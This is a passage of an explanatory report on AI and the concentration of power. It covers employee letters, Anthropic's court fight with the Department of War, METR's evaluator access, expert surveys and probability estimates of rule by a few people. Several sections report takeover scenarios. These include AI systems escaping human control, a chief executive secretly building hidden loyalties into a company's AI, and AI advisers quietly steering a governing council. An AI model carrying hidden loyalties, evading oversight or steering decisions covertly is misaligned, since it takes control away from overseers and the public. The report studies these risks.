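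No side has conceded the main question yet. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and Transformer expects it will be much more likely to pass a strong AI law. Trump would still have to sign the law, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto. Companies have written drafts, paid for campaigns and decided what to propose, but they need a government to bind their competitors.

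### What independents achieved, and whose permission they needed

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not need permission to sign, but each depended on an employer who might object. Less than two months later, several of their chief executives called for a slowdown. The timing suggests the letter had some influence, though the executives may already have agreed with it or had the same worries.

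The signatures mattered because these people are hard to replace. An employer that ignores them risks losing the staff who build its models. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this leverage, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A similar letter in a few years might carry less weight, even with more signatures.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Civil-liberties groups, 149 former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians also backed Anthropic. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes outside support for the other side. Outside parties can need the court's permission to file. The appeals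 court admitted the organisations' briefs but refused a one-page submission from a private individual, and it then ruled against Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, depended much more on permission. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. They can find problems that no outsider could see and report them publicly. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. But METR has this access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic gives other evaluators less. Amodei's November plan would legally require frontier companies to have evaluators inside them. If Congress adopted it, METR's access would depend less on Anthropic's goodwill and more on the government's.

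Security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's source code is public, so anyone may examine it, and the researchers did so with models from OpenAI and Google, The Next Web reported. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported five days later that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy machines, but that there was no known mass exploitation.

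A few researchers with rented models had made some of the world's largest websites respond within days. OpenAI or Google could have refused them access, but the researchers could have switched to another supplier, and open-weight models can already do some of this work. They still relied on PHP's developers to write a fix and on thousands of site owners to install it. Criminals are also free to search public code for flaws.

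In Taiwan, by contrast, independents and the government work together. In 2014 volunteers from g0v, a group of civic programmers, helped create vTaiwan, a process for public discussion of new laws. A year later vTaiwan took up the dispute between the taxi trade and Uber. Participants used Polis, a program in which people vote on one another's short statements but cannot reply to them. Polis groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that win support across the groups. People on both sides agreed on points such as insurance and proper licences for drivers, and the government used these in its new rules.

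In February 2020, when face masks were scarce, a programmer built a map of shops that had them. The government then published pharmacies' stock figures, and volunteers used these to build more than a hundred maps and other tools. In 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them joined an online discussion of fraudulent advertisements. Parliament passed a law that summer requiring online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

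All three Taiwanese efforts relied on officials who chose to listen. The programmers could build a mask map themselves, but only the government had reliable stock figures, and vTaiwan's conclusions were not binding. Cooperation with the government also gave participants a reach that the PHP researchers and the letter's signatories lacked, because a law can change what every platform does. Taiwan is a small democracy, and Audrey Tang, its digital minister for several years, came from the same circle of programmers. A government that saw volunteers as opponents could have ended most of this work by withholding its data.

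### Discipline in China

The best-known Chinese contest began much as Anthropic's did, with public criticism. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, complained in a speech that financial regulators were holding back innovation. Ten days later the authorities stopped the sale of shares in Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which had expected to raise at least $34 billion. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), and the company publicly accepted the penalty. Ma largely disappeared from public life for a time and gave up control of Ant in 2023.

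Chinese regulators had reasons besides the speech to act against Ant and Alibaba. Ant was arranging a huge number of loans while banks carried most of the risk, and Alibaba had stopped merchants from selling on rival sites. American officials also had a legitimate concern about relying on a supplier that disagreed with them. But Judge Lin found that they had punished Anthropic for its criticism, so officials outside China have also wanted to make an example of a critic.

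Anthropic had more ways to respond than Alibaba did. It sued within two weeks and obtained a temporary order from the California court before the end of March. It continued to criticise the government, sell to other customers and give money to a campaign group. Its competitors' employees could support it openly. Alibaba had no realistic prospect of finding a court that would overrule the Communist Party's leadership, and no opposition party to fund.

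Even so, the Chinese government needs its technology companies. When it called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent about the H200, it needed them to tell it how many chips they could use and for what. In February 2025, when China wanted faster growth and better AI, Xi Jinping invited Ma and other founders to a televised meeting about the private sector. The state had already made it clear that it was in charge, so it could be friendlier to them.

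Some recent American practice resembles China's more than it used to. The government takes a share of Nvidia's sales to China, a president helped a chief executive get his job back, and the defence department tried to cut a company off from its customers. American courts stopped part of the defence department's effort after months of public argument, with the contract terms, emails and threats all on the record.

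Chinese companies and officials settle most of their differences in private, so the public record probably understates how often the state gets its way. A Chinese developer that wanted Anthropic's two restrictions in a military contract might well have dropped them after one meeting, and nobody outside the room would know about the dispute.

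## Expert surveys and probability estimates

No contest between AI companies and governments has left a handful of people in control of a country or the world, so researchers can't estimate the likelihood of that outcome from past cases. They have instead asked experts how likely they think it is, and a few writers have published their own estimates.

### How 272 experts rated the risk

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the experts see everyone's answers and reasons and may change their own. This clears up disagreements caused by misreading a question and stops famous panelists from swaying the rest, but it can't correct a mistake the whole panel shares.

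In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited 826 people whom they had identified or colleagues had nominated, and 163 of these took part. The other participants volunteered or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part, and 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America.

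For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

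| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralisation came fourth, but a gap of 0.02 points is too small to matter. Its estimate of 18 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8 percent, which includes the averages for the other four risks. Practical measures reduced this estimate by less than they did for the three risks above it. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and that technical fixes alone can hardly reverse this.

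All the experts, whatever their field, also named the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 percent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. The worry is common, though more than three-quarters of the experts left it out of their top three.

The panel agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. For most risks, it gave the main responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. But the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues list power centralisation among the risks with more disagreement, because there are no historical cases to go by. An average can hide such a split. If nine experts in ten put the chance at 10 percent and the tenth at 90 percent, the average would be 18 percent.

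The experts were rating "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so 18 percent is not the chance that a small group takes over. The $100 billion is also only about a ninth of the spending commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026. An expert who expected AI to make inequality very costly, but democracy to survive, could reasonably have given a high probability.

### A 23 percent chance of rule by fewer than 25 people

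*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

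| Route | Who leads it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | A head of government | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | A head of government and a company | One of the two largest routes |
| All routes that involve only company leaders | A company | About 8% in total |
| All routes together | | About 23% |

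By subtraction, routes involving someone other than a company leader account for about 15 of the 23 points. Most of the total involves a head of government. nonplus gives companies a lower figure mainly because governments can monitor and restrain their own companies.

The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts makes it easier to criticise but not necessarily more accurate. If a route needs three things to happen, and each has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the route has a 12.5 percent chance overall. At 60 percent per step, the overall chance is 21.6 percent, but few people could say whether 50 or 60 percent was right for any step.

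The two premises affect the answer more than any single route does. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 percent chance of success if it does, would cut the 23 percent to about 9. Fifty percent is not unusually pessimistic. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who led safety work at the American government's main AI agency until 2026, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can, though he hopes they will be more careful. The 14 points removed from the estimate include cases where alignment fails and AI systems might take control from everyone, including the 25 people.

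The next most important input is how well governments watch their AI companies. Suppose the 8 percent figure assumes that governments stop 80 percent of attempts by company leaders. If they stopped only 60 percent, twice as many attempts would succeed, so the figure would rise to 16 percent and the total to about 31 percent, minus some overlap between routes.

For the autocratic route, much depends on whether a country such as China can overtake the United States despite having far less compute, and on how well autocracies can use AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a problem that has always weakened autocracies. Able subordinates are the best placed to mount a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly. Gunitsky, writing about work with the security expert Bruce Schneier, explains that AI could help a dictator by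 monitoring or replacing officials. If it worked, autocracies would lose one of their main handicaps. But Gunitsky also recalls a Stanisław Lem story in which a robot king makes himself part of every corner of his capital so that nobody can betray him, and his own dreams then plot against him.

### Company leaders or heads of government

Some forecasters worry more about company leaders. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI systems escape human control. In the other, the American government partly nationalises AI, and the head of the leading company becomes one of several members of a committee that oversees it. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) adds a third possibility, in which the chief executive secretly makes the company's AI loyal to themselves. Kastner calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could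 in effect become dictator of the world.

Kastner and nonplus disagree mainly about what a government would notice. In Kastner's scenario, the AI systems have hidden loyalties and nobody outside the company can properly check them, so officials see no reason to use their power and even order mergers that remove the company's competitors. Evaluators inside companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could therefore greatly lower the risk, but only if they can detect hidden loyalties.

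Part of the disagreement is about how to classify a takeover that involves both a government and a company. A president who teamed up with an AI company would need its chief executive, so company leaders take part in more than 8 of the 23 points. 80,000 Hours gives an example with an invented company, Apex AI. In its scenario, the American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the AI systems that advise the council. Six years later, its executives could take over openly but don't need to, because those systems steer every major decision their way. An observer would probably have classed this as a government project at the start and a company takeover at the end.

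80,000 Hours reports that experts disagree about whether the greatest danger comes from deliberate seizures of power, from economic forces or from people losing the ability to understand what is happening. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing that analysis, adds that researchers also differ over whether to worry more about the head of an AI company or a head of state, and that the profile does not represent a consensus. Someone who expects a deliberate seizure has reason to focus on whoever commands an army, while someone who expects power to come through wealth will look at companies and may not think a group as small as 25 is the right thing to forecast.

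### If AI spreads slowly

Many sceptics doubt that AI will replace people fast enough for any of this to happen. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, such as law and accounting, and a 50 percent chance that, once it can, it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years. People could therefore quite possibly still be doing most office work in the early 2040s. The post notes that others, including *AI as Normal Technology*, suggest adoption may take even longer. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being useful in most jobs to being used in them, although AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

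Slow adoption would give workers more years of bargaining power and legislators more time to write rules. It is a good reason to doubt that the intelligence curse will arrive soon. It gives less protection against a coup, which needs much less automation. An AI company can also use its own model on the day it finishes training, while hospitals and law firms may take years to adopt it, and that delay would increase the company's advantage.

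Naam (2026), a technologist and novelist, considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI but expects competition to keep power spread out. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* argues that rival companies make a monopoly less likely and that open-weight models make it less likely still. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one company will leave the rest behind, but a weaker one to the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate, because a head of government with a loyal army could give orders to ten competing companies as easily as to one. Naam would reconsider if a single AI model could pose a real risk of human extinction, since wide access would then be dangerous in itself.

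### How good AI forecasters have been

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records across many subjects, did about as badly as the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would be only 32 percent by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

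Saeri and colleagues warn in the Delphi study that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that their own panel may be less well calibrated. That would normally be a reason to lower the panel's 18 percent, but superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on recent AI questions, which weakens the case for doing so. The revenue forecasts are also evidence against slow adoption, because revenue measures what customers buy.

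Todd's results are weaker evidence about power. Someone can predict test scores well without knowing whether soldiers would obey an illegal order or whether a court could stop a president. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, though the post's author helped write that scenario. This success gives the AI Futures Project some authority on how fast AI will improve, but much less on what a chief executive could hide from the government.

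Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116. The two questions are not identical, but the 69-year gap between the answers is large. The 25-person limit in nonplus's estimate could have a similar effect, because it would count a ruling committee of 24 but not one of 30.

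Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise probabilities of catastrophe in general. Its two authors disclaim any expertise in AI but have spent years criticising predictions of environmental disaster. They recommend examining the paths to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the arithmetic. nonplus sets out the paths and describes the ranges around the estimates as wide. The estimates still lack a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases, because although coups are common enough to count, nobody has attempted one with superintelligence.

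Few people have made such estimates, and they are not independent of one another. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem. Rose Hadshar wrote its profile of the problem, co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and works at Forethought, which published the 23 percent estimate. Because of these ties, agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected ones. The concern extends beyond this group. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball calls concentration of power the largest and most serious category of AI risk in the long run, but he gives no probability. Ball leads a research team at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity.

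Events may never show which forecaster was right. Suppose one gives a 23 percent chance that a small group will take control by the end of the century, and another gives 5 percent. If it happens, the first will have given that outcome 4.6 times the probability the second did. If it doesn't, the second will have given that outcome only about 1.2 times the probability the first did, and nobody will know until the century ends. It would be easier to score forecasts about nearer events, such as whether any army will have robots that obey one official by 2030, or whether outside evaluators will find a loyalty that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model.
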